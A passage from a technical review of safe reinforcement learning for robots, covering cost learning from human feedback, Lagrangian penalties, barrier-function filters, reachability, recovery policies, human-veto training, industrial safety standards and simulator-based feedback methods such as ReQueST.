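| Pressing buttons | 40 | 38.3 / 9.0 | 37.5 / 8.7 | 50.8 / 9.0 | 4.3 / −2.0 |

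The standard model exceeded the limit by 20% to 35%, as the argument predicts. RLSF was so cautious that it hardly did the tasks. It had done far better on similar tasks in the paper that introduced it, but there the evaluator labelled every step.

The dead zone is crude because it raises the cost of every unsafe trajectory without any evidence about how severe each one was. Its size also has to be tuned. In the researchers' tests, 0.1 was too small and 2 made the robot overcautious. On a simulated walking task, the standard model stayed within the limit and earned more reward than PbCRL, so the underestimate doesn't occur on every task. Li, Ruan and Geng also assume that people never make mistakes in their answers.

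### Skipping the cost model

A robot's cost model has to score every step, whereas a text assistant's scores one finished answer. If the robot's model underestimates the cost by 0.01 per step, the total after 1,000 steps is 10 too low, which is half the cost limit on the goal-reaching task. Errors in the reward model add up in the same way, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards behaviour that benefits from both kinds of error. For this reason, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) introduces PreSa, a method that trains the policy directly on people's answers, without either model.

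PreSa learns from recorded pairs. For each pair, a person says which segment did the task better, and labels each segment safe or unsafe. The algorithm first clones the recorded behaviour to get a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It then gives each segment a score for how much more likely the new policy has made it:

$$S(\tau)=\beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

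A similar score replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, so training makes preferred segments more likely. For safety, the algorithm compares each score with the average $\bar S$. Safe segments should score above it and unsafe ones below it, which gives the constraint

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-y\,(S(\tau)-\bar S)}}\right]\ge\delta,$$

where $y$ is $+1$ for a safe segment and $-1$ for an unsafe one. With $\beta=1$, a safe segment reaches 0.95 when training has raised its probability about 20 times as much as that of an average segment. If the data as a whole fall short of $\delta$, the algorithm gives safety more weight relative to the preferences.

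This limits how well the policy separates the recorded segments, not how often the robot has accidents, so a $\delta$ of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of the robot's movements will be safe.

With 10,000 computer-labelled pairs per task, PreSa kept within the cost limit on 31 of 38 simulated tasks. A version of Safe RLHF adapted to robots did so on 12, counting one exactly on the limit, though it earned more reward on average. PreSa sometimes exceeded the limit by a wide margin, and its cost on one simulated hopping robot was almost six times the limit. With 10% of the safety labels flipped to mimic careless labelling, PreSa still met the limit on all four tasks tested, but with 30% flipped it failed on two.

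Gong and colleagues also collected real human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. People who didn't know which method had produced each drive then judged the results:

| Training method | Feedback | Safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| PreSa | Task preferences and safety labels | 85% |
| Preference learning without a constraint | One overall preference covering both | 77% |
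| Adapted Safe RLHF | Separate reward and cost models | 63% |

The first two rows come closest to directly testing whether people should judge safety separately. The difference favours separate labels, but it amounts to roughly five drives in 60 (about 30 per task), which could be chance. The gap between PreSa and Safe RLHF is firmer evidence for avoiding the intermediate models. Even with the best method, about one drive in seven was unsafe.

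### Finding the safety rules that people share

Many existing collections of comparisons have no safety labels, and the people who answered wanted different things. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to recover the safety judgements that such people have in common. They split each person's reward into a personal part and a shared part:

$$r(s,a,z)=r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z)+r_{\text{share}}(s,a).$$

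Here $z$ stands for the person's goals, and the shared part deducts $K$ points for anything unsafe. If a trajectory has 50 steps and each step can add or subtract at most 1 personal point, two trajectories differ by at most 100 personal points. If $K$ is above 100, everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one, and a single reward model trained on enough of their answers would score the safe one higher too.

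But that reward model also learns the majority's goals. In one simulated running task, most of the answers came from people who wanted the robot to stand still, and the model rewarded standing still. When the model's score is added to the reward for a new task, a small weight on the score leaves the robot unsafe, while a large weight makes it do what the majority wanted instead of the new task.

Lin and Brown combine behaviours instead of rewards. Their method groups people's answers by the goals they suggest and trains one low-level policy, or skill, for each group. For a new task, a second policy learns only which skill to use at each moment. Since every skill was learned from people who rejected unsafe behaviour, switching between skills should also be safe.

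The table shows averages over six simulated tasks. Cost is scaled so that a robot trained on the task alone scores 1, and reward so that a method that knows the true safety rule scores 1.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus one learned preference score | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combining skills (two versions) | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Separate comparisons about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |

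When one group supplied ten times as many answers as the others, the skill method lost less than 0.02 of its reward, while the combined score lost at least 0.1. The last row suggests that asking about safety separately is still better if people are available to answer. The skill method is more useful for comparisons already collected for another purpose.

### Where the unsafe examples come from

Accidents are rare, so most of these methods use data in which unsafe behaviour is common. In the four PreSa tasks with published counts, between 35% and 83% of the segments were unsafe, depending on the task and the cost limit. If only one trajectory in 1,000 contained a collision, a dataset of the same size (20,000 segments) might include about 20 unsafe segments. Nobody has shown that the methods would still work with so few.

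| Method | What people provide | What it learns | Source of unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse constrained reinforcement learning | Safe demonstrations | A constraint | Usually the learner's own practice |
| CF-KKT | Safe demonstrations | A constraint | Imagined trajectories |
| Papadimitriou and Brown | Ranked groups of trajectories | Penalties | Bad examples in the rankings |
| RLSF | Safe or unsafe labels | A cost function | The learner's own practice |
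| PbCRL | Comparisons and labels | A cost function | Recordings, then practice |
| PreSa | Comparisons and labels | A policy | Recordings |
| Lin and Brown | Comparisons from people with different goals | A set of skills | Recordings |

In a simulator, the learner can have as many accidents as it needs. Chirra and colleagues labelled single steps because their untrained driving policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have received the same label. On a real road, that policy would have crashed repeatedly during the first round of data collection. Learning from recordings is safer for the learner, but an earlier robot had to behave dangerously to produce them. CF-KKT doesn't need recordings of dangerous behaviour, but it learns its model of what happens after each action only from safe demonstrations, so the model may be wrong in situations they don't cover.

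All the results above come from simulation, and apart from the driving study, the experiments with labels and rankings mostly used answers computed from a known rule. Human raters can overlook a hazard such as a knife or disagree with each other, but answers computed from the true cost function have neither problem. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the answers at random, their robots' costs rose.

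Disagreement among raters is harder to handle than random error. Suppose 60% of raters think the arm can safely pass a knife 25 centimetres from a guest, and 40% think it can't. A classifier trained on all their labels would estimate a 60% chance that the movement is safe, so RLSF's rule would give it a cost of zero. The majority would then set the limit for everyone, including the people who objected. A developer could use the strictest rater's labels instead, but then one very nervous rater could stop the arm from serving half the table. Collecting more labels would give a more precise estimate of how many raters object, but it wouldn't settle whose judgement should set the limit.

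## Keeping a robot safe while it explores

Even if everyone agrees that a knife must stay at least 30 centimetres from a guest, the robot still has to learn to serve dinner within that limit. A *safe final policy* respects the limit once training is over. *Safe training* is stricter because it also requires the robot to respect the limit from its first attempt. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly. Its final policy may be excellent, but the crashes make its training unsafe. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei apply the stricter standard to robots that interact with people, which should never injure anyone while exploring.

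### Putting a price on violations

The *Lagrangian method* is a common way to train a policy with a cost budget. It turns the budget into a price that changes during training. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) and *SGPC* (2026) both discuss this family of methods, which solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

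Here $J_r$ is the policy's expected reward, $J_c$ is its expected cost, $d$ is the cost budget, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty and adjusting the penalty. The penalty rises if the policy has exceeded the budget and falls, though never below zero, if the policy has stayed within it.

If a robot is limited to 0.01 collisions per episode but collides in 50 of its first 1,000 episodes, its rate of 0.05 is 0.04 too high. With a step size of 50, the penalty for each collision then rises by 2 points. The penalty rises only after the robot has collided, so the robot learns about danger from accidents. Even a robot that meets the limit can collide ten times in 1,000 training episodes.

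The penalty for unsafe behaviour also adjusts late. It falls while the robot behaves well, until risky behaviour again earns more reward than it loses in penalties. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* reports that such swings make many methods return repeatedly to high-reward, high-risk policies. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjusted the penalty with a control engineering technique that corrects for disturbances, and cut violations by up to 74%. This makes the swings smaller, but the robot still learns from its violations.

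Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied the Lagrangian method to VLAs. Their simulated robot searched homes for objects and picked them up. The researchers filled the homes with hazards such as narrow corners, crowded fragile items, lit stoves and knives balanced on table edges. They compared the result with FLaRe, a method that trains the same kind of model for task success alone:

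| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per episode, FLaRe | Cost per episode, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Picking it up | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Finding it and picking it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, cost fell by 84% and success rose slightly. The hazards in the training homes mattered as much as the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues trained on simple one-room scenes without these hazards, cost on the object search was 5.0 instead of 1.9. They also tested the robots on impossible tasks. FLaRe's robot kept bumping into things and accumulated an average cost of 72, while SafeVLA's tended to stop after exploring for a while and accumulated 2.2.

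The budget, however, allowed far more violations than people would accept at home. The researchers set it at 20% of FLaRe's cost, or about 2.3 violations per episode for the object search. Every violation adds 1 to the cost, so a falling knife counts the same as a bump against a door. The costs in the table also describe the finished policy, after 15 to 25 million steps of simulated practice. They show that constrained training can produce a much safer policy, but not that a real robot could safely go through the training.

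### Checking each action with a barrier function

A safety filter can act before the first accident. One common design uses a *control barrier function*, a number $h$ that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a robot that must stay half a metre from a wall, $h$ is the distance to the wall minus 0.5. The filter limits how fast this margin may shrink:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha\,h.$$

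The closing speed is the rate at which $h$ shrinks, so it may not exceed $\alpha$ times the remaining margin. The designer chooses the rate $\alpha$:

| Distance from the wall | Margin $h$ | Top closing speed, $\alpha=1$ per second | Top closing speed, $\alpha=4$ per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 6.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
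| 0.5 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The permitted speed reaches zero exactly at the limit, so a robot that obeys the rule never crosses it. At every control step, the filter does the following:

1. The policy proposes a velocity.
2. The filter measures the margin and calculates the top closing speed.
3. If the proposal is slow enough, the filter passes it on unchanged.
4. If it is too fast, the filter replaces it with the closest velocity that obeys the rule.

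Imagine the robot one metre from the wall, proposing to move towards it at 0.8 m/s and along it at 0.3 m/s. With $\alpha=1$, the filter reduces the first speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the second alone. For a single barrier, the whole correction is one short formula. Let $a$ be the direction in which $h$ grows fastest, multiplied by how fast it grows, and let $v$ be the proposed velocity. When $a\cdot v$ is below $-\alpha h$, the filter sends

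$$v_{\text{safe}}=v+\frac{-\alpha h-a\cdot v}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a.$$

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, including that the robot can change speed instantly. Following this simple barrier's limit at two metres from the wall requires braking at 1.5 m/s² when $\alpha=1$, but at 24 m/s² when $\alpha=4$, more than twice the acceleration of gravity. The filter also has to run often. At one command every 2.5 seconds, the fastest rate Berman and colleagues measured for language models, a robot two metres away could set off at a permitted 1.5 m/s and hit the wall before the next check. The filter therefore has to run in a separate, faster control loop.

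People are harder to protect than walls because they move. A guest who leans towards the robot reduces the safety margin even if the robot stands still. According to *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction*, a barrier with a fixed margin can't account for a human partner's changing behaviour, and deployed systems violate the assumptions behind such barriers' safety guarantees. A designer can widen the margin to allow for the fastest plausible movement, but then the robot may be unable to get close enough to hand anyone a plate.

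### Training with a filter, then removing it

A filter can also hide what the policy has failed to learn. If it always stops the robot short of the wall, a policy can keep proposing to drive into the wall and lose nothing. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, added a second signal. Their method filters actions during simulated training and also deducts reward whenever the policy proposes something the filter has to change. They tested four kinds of training on a simple navigation task, in over 1,000 random environments:

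| Signals used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | not tested | 51.4% |
| Task reward and safety reward | not tested | 91.9% |
| Task reward and filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| All three | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with the filter but without the safety reward came to depend on the filter, and did worse once it was turned off than a policy with no safety training. Adding the safety reward fixed this. Training with both scored 92.7%, against 91.9% for the safety reward alone, a difference that could be chance. When the researchers added random disturbances to the motion, the gap widened to 91.7% against 87.6%. The filter's benefit was clearer during practice, when it prevented violations and sped up learning.

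Yang and colleagues then moved policies from the simulator to a Unitree G1 humanoid without further training and without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed 30-centimetre steps, where a policy without the safety training stumbled. For the stairs, the barrier measured the distance between the moving foot and the next riser. These tests were demonstrations, so they don't give a failure rate.

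The researchers left the filter out because a humanoid has little computing power to spare and noisy sensors make the margin uncertain. But in the table, the best policy failed in about 73 of 1,000 runs without the filter, compared with 10 with it. If the robot can run a reliable filter near people, there is little reason to remove it.

### Knowing when it is too late to brake

A robot can be inside the limit and already certain to break it. Suppose it brakes at no more than 2 m/s² and approaches the wall at 2 m/s. It needs one metre to stop. At 1.2 metres from the wall it has only 0.7 metres before the limit, so it will end up 0.3 metres too close whatever it does. *Reachability analysis* finds such states by calculating the smallest margin that the robot would reach if it took the best possible evasive action from now on:

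$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t}\,h(s_t).$$

In the example, $V$ is −0.3 although $h$ is still +0.7. The robot can explore freely while $V$ is well above zero, but has to switch to the evasive action before $V$ reaches zero. Unlike the simple barrier, this calculation accounts for the robot's limited braking.

Exact calculation becomes impractical for robots with many joints, so researchers train networks to estimate $V$ or the safe region. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested three ways of training such networks on 15 systems. Training without supervision was unreliable. With supervision from sampled points, the estimated safe region shrank to nothing on three systems, including a drone and the body of a four-legged robot. A filter based on an empty region blocks every action, safe or not. The paper's own form of supervision avoided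 both problems.

Tayal and Nambi use reachability to fine-tune VLAs from camera images. Their method, ShieldVLA, trains the robot to improve task reward inside the estimated safe region and to return to safety when it nears the edge. Unlike the Lagrangian method, it doesn't have to weigh reward against cost everywhere. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA reduced safety costs by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. As with SafeVLA, these results were measured after training.

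### Handing over to a recovery policy

A legged robot that is losing its balance needs a sequence of good movements, so correcting a single action may not save it. A *recovery policy* is a second controller that takes over until the robot is back in a safe position. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe region around upright standing. When the robot leaves the region, the recovery policy brings it back. The region starts small and grows during training.

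This arrangement creates a problem for on-policy algorithms such as PPO. If the recovery policy made the save, training on those steps as usual credits or blames the main policy for movements it didn't choose. The solution in *SafeExplorer* is to leave the recovery steps out of the policy update but keep their effect on the total reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t\,:\,s_t\ \text{in the safe region}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\,R(\tau)\Big].$$

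Here $R(\tau)$ is the reward of the whole rollout, including the recovery. A separate term trains the main policy to imitate only successful recoveries.

In simulation, this reduced falls during training by a factor of 255 on one two-legged runner, 43 on a four-legged robot called Ant and 21 on a model of the Unitree Go1, compared with ordinary PPO. The final reward was at least as high. But the method requires a reliable recovery controller, which someone first has to build or train. On Ant, 8.7% of recovery attempts ended in a fall, so ten attempts carry about a 60% chance of at least one fall if the attempts are independent.

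Daneshmand and colleagues say their work doesn't show that such training is practical on hardware, because they used an amount of practice that only a simulator can provide. They also accept that a robot can't guarantee safety at every step of training if it starts without knowing how its actions change the world, so they try to minimise falls rather than promise to prevent them all.

### Exploring outward from known safe behaviour

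When the designer knows at least one safe way to do a task, the robot can start there and gradually widen the range of what it tries. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, does this for adjustable settings such as speed or grip force. For example, a robot carrying a bowl of soup at 0.2 m/s might keep the soup 10 millimetres below the rim. The designer assumes that this margin shrinks by at most 50 millimetres for each additional metre per second, so the robot can safely try any speed up to 0.4 m/s. If it finds a margin of 6 millimetres there, it can go up to 0.52 m/s.

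Real measurements are noisy, so the algorithm keeps an estimate $\mu$ of the safety margin for each setting $a$, together with an uncertainty $\sigma$, and tries only settings for which

$$\mu(a)-\beta\,\sigma(a)\ge 0.$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the robot more cautious. The exoskeleton study used a similar rule to avoid gaits that wearers would dislike, but it started from a random gait, whereas SafeOpt needs a safe starting point. SafeOpt's guarantee also depends on a correct assumption about how quickly danger can grow. If the soup begins to slosh violently at 0.5 m/s, the robot may not detect the danger before it spills the soup.

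*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this approach to robots whose actions have partly random results. In two tests, a comparison method that ignored the randomness exceeded the safety threshold of 4, entering states with values of 4.05 and 6.94, while the new method reached the goal safely. In larger experiments, the new method still had some safety violations, mainly because of poorly chosen settings in its model of danger. Reducing $\beta$ helped the robot complete more tasks but made it less safe.

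### Letting a person, then a classifier, veto actions

All these designs need a formula for danger, a model of the robot or a working recovery policy. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to do without them by having a person supervise an agent as it played Atari games for four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something the researchers had defined as catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier on the person's decisions and used it to block actions for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

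In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent learned to play well without a single catastrophe, whereas agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The dangers in Road Runner were more varied, and the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged. The blocker still reduced deaths fifty-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. At the lower rate per command, a robot sending 50 commands a second would have an accident every 200 seconds on average.

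The researchers gave some agents a large penalty for each catastrophe without blocking any, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, as the agent avoided the forbidden zone, it forgot what it had learned about the zone and had to enter it again to relearn it. A robot that keeps learning after its developers remove a filter could have the same problem.

Human blocking also has limits, which the researchers avoided by slowing the games down so that the person could keep up and by choosing only catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent. They estimated that other games would need years of human attention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) transfers more of this work to a learned agent, which decides when to intervene, what to do and when to hand control back. A person still stays ready to take over.

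### Limits on force and speed

A robot can also be built so that its mistakes do less damage. Limits on motor force and speed apply to every action, including ones its designers didn't anticipate, and they work from the first attempt. Limiting speed is especially important because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms has 2 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s and 0.5 joules at half that speed.

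The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers complete applications and robot cells. BSI's *ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) lists Part 2's publication date as 5 February 2025. According to The Robot Report, the revision incorporated the guidance in ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate document on robots that share a workspace with people.

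IBF Solutions explains that the standard for robots without safety fences distinguishes contact that clamps a body part, so that the person can't move away, from contact that only pushes it. The standard sets force limits, which usually matter for broad surfaces such as the robot's arm, and pressure limits for sharp edges and tools. A force of 20 newtons produces 100 times as much pressure on a square millimetre of blade as on a square centimetre of padding, so an arm that can safely bump into a guest is still dangerous when it is holding a knife.

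The table-setting robot would fall outside ISO 10218. Part 1's scope, as given in Genorma's *ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), excludes household products, medical robots and service robots in places open to the public. Part 2 also excludes places with public access (ISO, 2025). A manufacturer of home robots could adopt similar limits voluntarily, but it couldn't cite compliance with ISO 10218 as evidence that learning in a kitchen is safe.

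### Spills and other hazards that distance doesn't measure

A filter that keeps a cup ten centimetres from every object may still let the robot tip coffee over a laptop. To prevent the spill, the robot has to recognise that the cup is full and that liquid damages electronics. Recognising this is harder than setting the barrier, which can be as simple as a maximum tilt of 15 degrees and a ban on the space above the laptop.

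Some researchers use general AI models to judge danger. In ShieldVLA, a vision-language model scores images against a written safety rubric, so nobody has to label how dangerous each step is. Bahety and colleagues' method likewise turns a spoken correction into a program that measures danger. In both cases, the robot has no protection against a hazard that the model fails to recognise.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes an earlier system, AutoRT, in which a language model proposes tasks for robots to practise and a filter rejects unsafe ones based on a written "robot constitution". The filter rejected only 17 of 31 unsafe proposals, so people still had to check the proposals. Newer models may do better, but checking proposals can't catch every danger. For example, "Bring the soup" is a safe request, but carrying it out becomes dangerous if a child runs across the robot's path.

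Filters that act while a robot is moving mostly address collisions. *VLSA* (2025) adds a safety layer to an existing vision-language-action (VLA) model without retraining it, because training with penalties puts no explicit limit on what a policy does when it runs. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, 2026) uses safety constraints to guide how a VLA generates actions. On the SafeLIBERO benchmark, this method avoided collisions in 82.8% of cases and completed 81.6% of tasks. Its largest gains over methods that correct one step at a time were on long tasks. About one case in six still ended in a collision, which is the easiest kind of danger to measure.

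### Practising on a real arm for six hours

Real robots can already practise with little help when mistakes have minor consequences. The *Physical AI* survey cites QT-Opt, in which seven robot arms made over 580,000 grasp attempts in about 800 robot-hours. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FIND, a more recent system that also chooses what to practise. It doesn't need anyone to put the objects back after each attempt.

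FIND works with eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging up a mug and taking it down. After each attempt, a vision-language model identifies which tasks are now possible. The system favours those the robot has recently failed at most often. If the robot succeeds at one possible task 90% of the time and at another 40% of the time, it practises the second six times as often. The vision-language model then compares pictures from before and after the attempt to judge whether the robot succeeded.

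The robot's original VLA, π0.5, stays frozen while a small network learns limited corrections to its actions. The robot uses a correction only when a critic predicts it will add enough reward. This protects the skill the robot already has, but the critic learns from task success and has no separate measure of danger.

Over five training runs, the average success rate, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and a person had to step in 30 times. In 21 of those cases the robot had dropped something in an awkward position, in seven it had left objects stuck together, and in two it had pushed an object out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

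This is good evidence that a real robot can improve mostly by itself on a table with cubes, a bowl, a drawer and a mug. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Fang and colleagues count the times a person had to fix the scene, but not collisions, excessive force or damage. A mug that fell hard and landed within reach wouldn't be counted. Choosing tasks by their failure rate would also be a poor rule for dangerous work, because the robot would spend most of its time on the tasks it was most likely to fail.

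### What the studies count

OpenAI argued for measuring the harm done during training years ago. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid costly mistakes while they learn. Later studies still use very different measures:

| Study | Where the learner practised | What the study counts during training | What it measures afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
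| *SafeVLA* | Simulated homes | No harm measure in its main results | Task success and violations |
| Yang and colleagues | Simulator | Safety violations | Success with and without the filter |
| Daneshmand and colleagues | Simulator | Falls | Final reward |
| Saunders and colleagues | Atari games | Catastrophes | Game score |
| Fang and colleagues | Real arm | Rescues of the scene by a person | Task success |

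Counting collisions during training can change which robot looks safer. Suppose robot A has 200 collisions during training and none afterwards, while robot B has 20 during training and then one in every 1,000 uses. A looks safer in a test of the finished policies, but B has fewer collisions in total until each robot has been used 180,000 times. A is probably better if the robot trains once in a laboratory and then serves thousands of homes, while B is probably better if every household's robot has to learn on site.

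Even a successful algorithm can make many mistakes during training, which its final score alone does not show. In a driving task in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a standard algorithm that practised in the task environment spent about 50,000 steps on forbidden grass before reaching its best score. Methods that trained entirely in a learned simulator took no unsafe steps in the task environment during training.

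### What caution costs

The total harm a robot causes during training is its accident rate multiplied by the amount of practice. If a filter cuts collisions from one in 100 episodes to one in 1,000 but doubles the practice needed from 1,000 episodes to 2,000, the total falls from ten collisions to two. The filter would increase total collisions only if the robot needed more than ten times as much practice.

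The experiments suggest that safeguards often don't slow learning. Yang and colleagues' filtered policies learned faster than unfiltered ones, *SafeExplorer* matched or exceeded PPO's final reward, and the blocked Atari agents improved faster than those that only received penalties. One likely reason is that an accident often ends an attempt, so a robot that avoids accidents gets more useful practice. All three results come from simulators or games with well-defined dangers, where the designers could set accurate limits.

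A safety limit does more harm when it is in the wrong place. With the barrier from the earlier example, a robot approaching the wall at the highest permitted speed takes 2.7 seconds to get from 2 metres away to 0.6 metres, compared with 0.9 seconds at a steady 1.5 m/s. That delay is easy to accept, but a filter that forbids a blade from touching anything would make peeling a cucumber impossible. SafeOpt can also miss good behaviour on the far side of a dangerous region. If soup spills at 0.6 m/s but not at 0.8 m/s, the robot never finds out that the higher speed is safe.

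A robot that has always stayed well away from guests has never practised what to do when one of them stumbles into its arm. If that happens, its policy has to extrapolate at the moment when a mistake would do the most harm. Practising this with real people would defeat the purpose of the safety filter, so the robot has to learn it another way, such as with a padded dummy or in a simulator.

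## Exploring inside a simulator or a learned model

In a simulator, a guest can stumble into the robot's arm a thousand times without getting hurt. People can also watch the simulated accidents and say which ones are unacceptable, which gives the reward model examples of bad outcomes that nobody had to stage in real life. But a simulated accident is only a prediction. Crowdworkers who rate a text assistant's answer read the answer itself, while someone who rates a simulated soup spill has to trust that real soup would behave the same way.

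### Physics simulators

A physics simulator, which engineers build by hand, computes motion from equations for gravity, friction, collisions and motor forces. Many robots now learn to walk in one. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the robotics company Figure trained a humanoid's walking policy entirely in simulation. Thousands of virtual robots walked in parallel, so a few hours of computing produced years of practice. They tripped, slipped and were pushed. Training rewarded the policy for imitating human walking, keeping to the requested speed, saving power and withstanding pushes.

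No virtual robot matches the real one exactly. Figure therefore gave each virtual robot different physical properties $\xi$ and trained one policy to do well across all of them, a technique called *domain randomisation*:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J_{\xi}(\pi)\big].$$

Here $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the policy's expected reward on a robot with properties $\xi$, and the designers choose the distribution $p(\xi)$. If the virtual floors have friction coefficients between 0.4 and 1.0, for example, a real floor at 0.6 falls within the training range, but a wet floor at 0.2 is outside it. Figure ran the same network on ten real robots without further tuning, but doesn't report how often they fell. The humanoid policy that Yang and colleagues trained with a safety filter also went straight from simulator to hardware.

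Walking suits this approach because the manufacturer knows the robot's body well and can vary the simulated ground. A kitchen is harder to simulate. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) notes that someone has to make or find a digital model of every object, that soft objects, liquids and people are difficult to simulate accurately, and that making the images realistic can take months of expert work. Cutting is also hard to simulate, because a cucumber bends under the blade and then becomes two objects. A simulated guest moves only in ways the programmer thought of, which may not include grabbing at a falling glass.

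Physics simulators are already useful for testing robots for hazards that a formula can describe. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks simulated rollouts for excessive contact force, disturbed objects, unstable grips and collisions between the robot's own parts. Fifteen policies succeeded at more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, yet 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe. In simulated kitchens, 38% to 56% of successful rollouts broke at least one safety rule.

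### ReQueST: asking about clips that never happened

When nobody can write down the physics, a robot can use a *learned simulator*, a network that takes the current camera image and a series of actions and predicts the images that would follow. ReQueST combines such a simulator with human feedback. In its later form, it has five steps:

1. People steer the robot through its surroundings, exploring widely but avoiding danger.
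2. A network trains on these recordings until it can predict what the robot would see after given actions.
3. An optimiser searches the learned simulator for action sequences that the current reward model scores very high or very low, and turns them into video clips.
4. People judge the clips, the reward model trains on their answers, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until people are satisfied.
5. The robot starts work. It simulates many possible action sequences, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the beginning of it and plans again.

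The high-scoring clips reveal bad behaviour that the reward model mistakenly rewards. In the feeding task that Tien and colleagues studied, the reward model favoured moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head. ReQueST's optimiser could produce a clip of that movement for someone to reject before a robot tried it. The low-scoring clips provide examples of dangerous behaviour that careful people would never record.

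Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced the method with two further kinds of clip. One kind makes several reward models disagree, which is a rough substitute for information gain, and the other differs as much as possible from clips that people have already labelled. For each kind, the optimiser solves

$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_{\tau}\;\big[J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)\big],$$

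where $J$ measures how well a clip serves its purpose, $p$ is its probability under the learned simulator, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of realism. Suppose a bizarre clip has $J=8$ and a log-probability of −20, while a plausible one has $J=5$ and −4. With $\lambda=0$ the optimiser picks the bizarre clip, which a person may not even understand. With $\lambda=0.5$ the totals are −2 and 3, so it picks the plausible one. If $\lambda$ is too high, the clips show only ordinary behaviour.

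In a simple two-dimensional navigation task, ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and the trained agent never entered one. The comparison methods identified none of them, and their agents failed 75% of the time. But a computer supplied the answers instead of a person, and Reddy and colleagues trained the learned simulator on random movements, which would have caused accidents on a real robot.

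### ReQueST with real people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used people for both jobs. Their agent moves through a virtual arena and collects apples. Two apples are in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge counts as unsafe.

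Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena and recorded 15,000 trajectories. Giving feedback took another 10 person-hours. People gave it as *reward sketches*, watching a short clip and drawing a curve between −1 and 1 with the mouse. The curve rises as the agent approaches an apple and goes negative near the edge. They sketched 500 clips of random movement, then 200 from the optimiser, half with high predicted reward and half with low. To act, the agent simulated 128 random sequences of 100 steps, carried out the first 50 steps of the best one and planned again.

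An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learned to collect all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times first. The ReQueST agent collected two of the three on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training. Contractors caused all of these events by mistake during the exploration. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried hard to prevent such mistakes and expect that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero.

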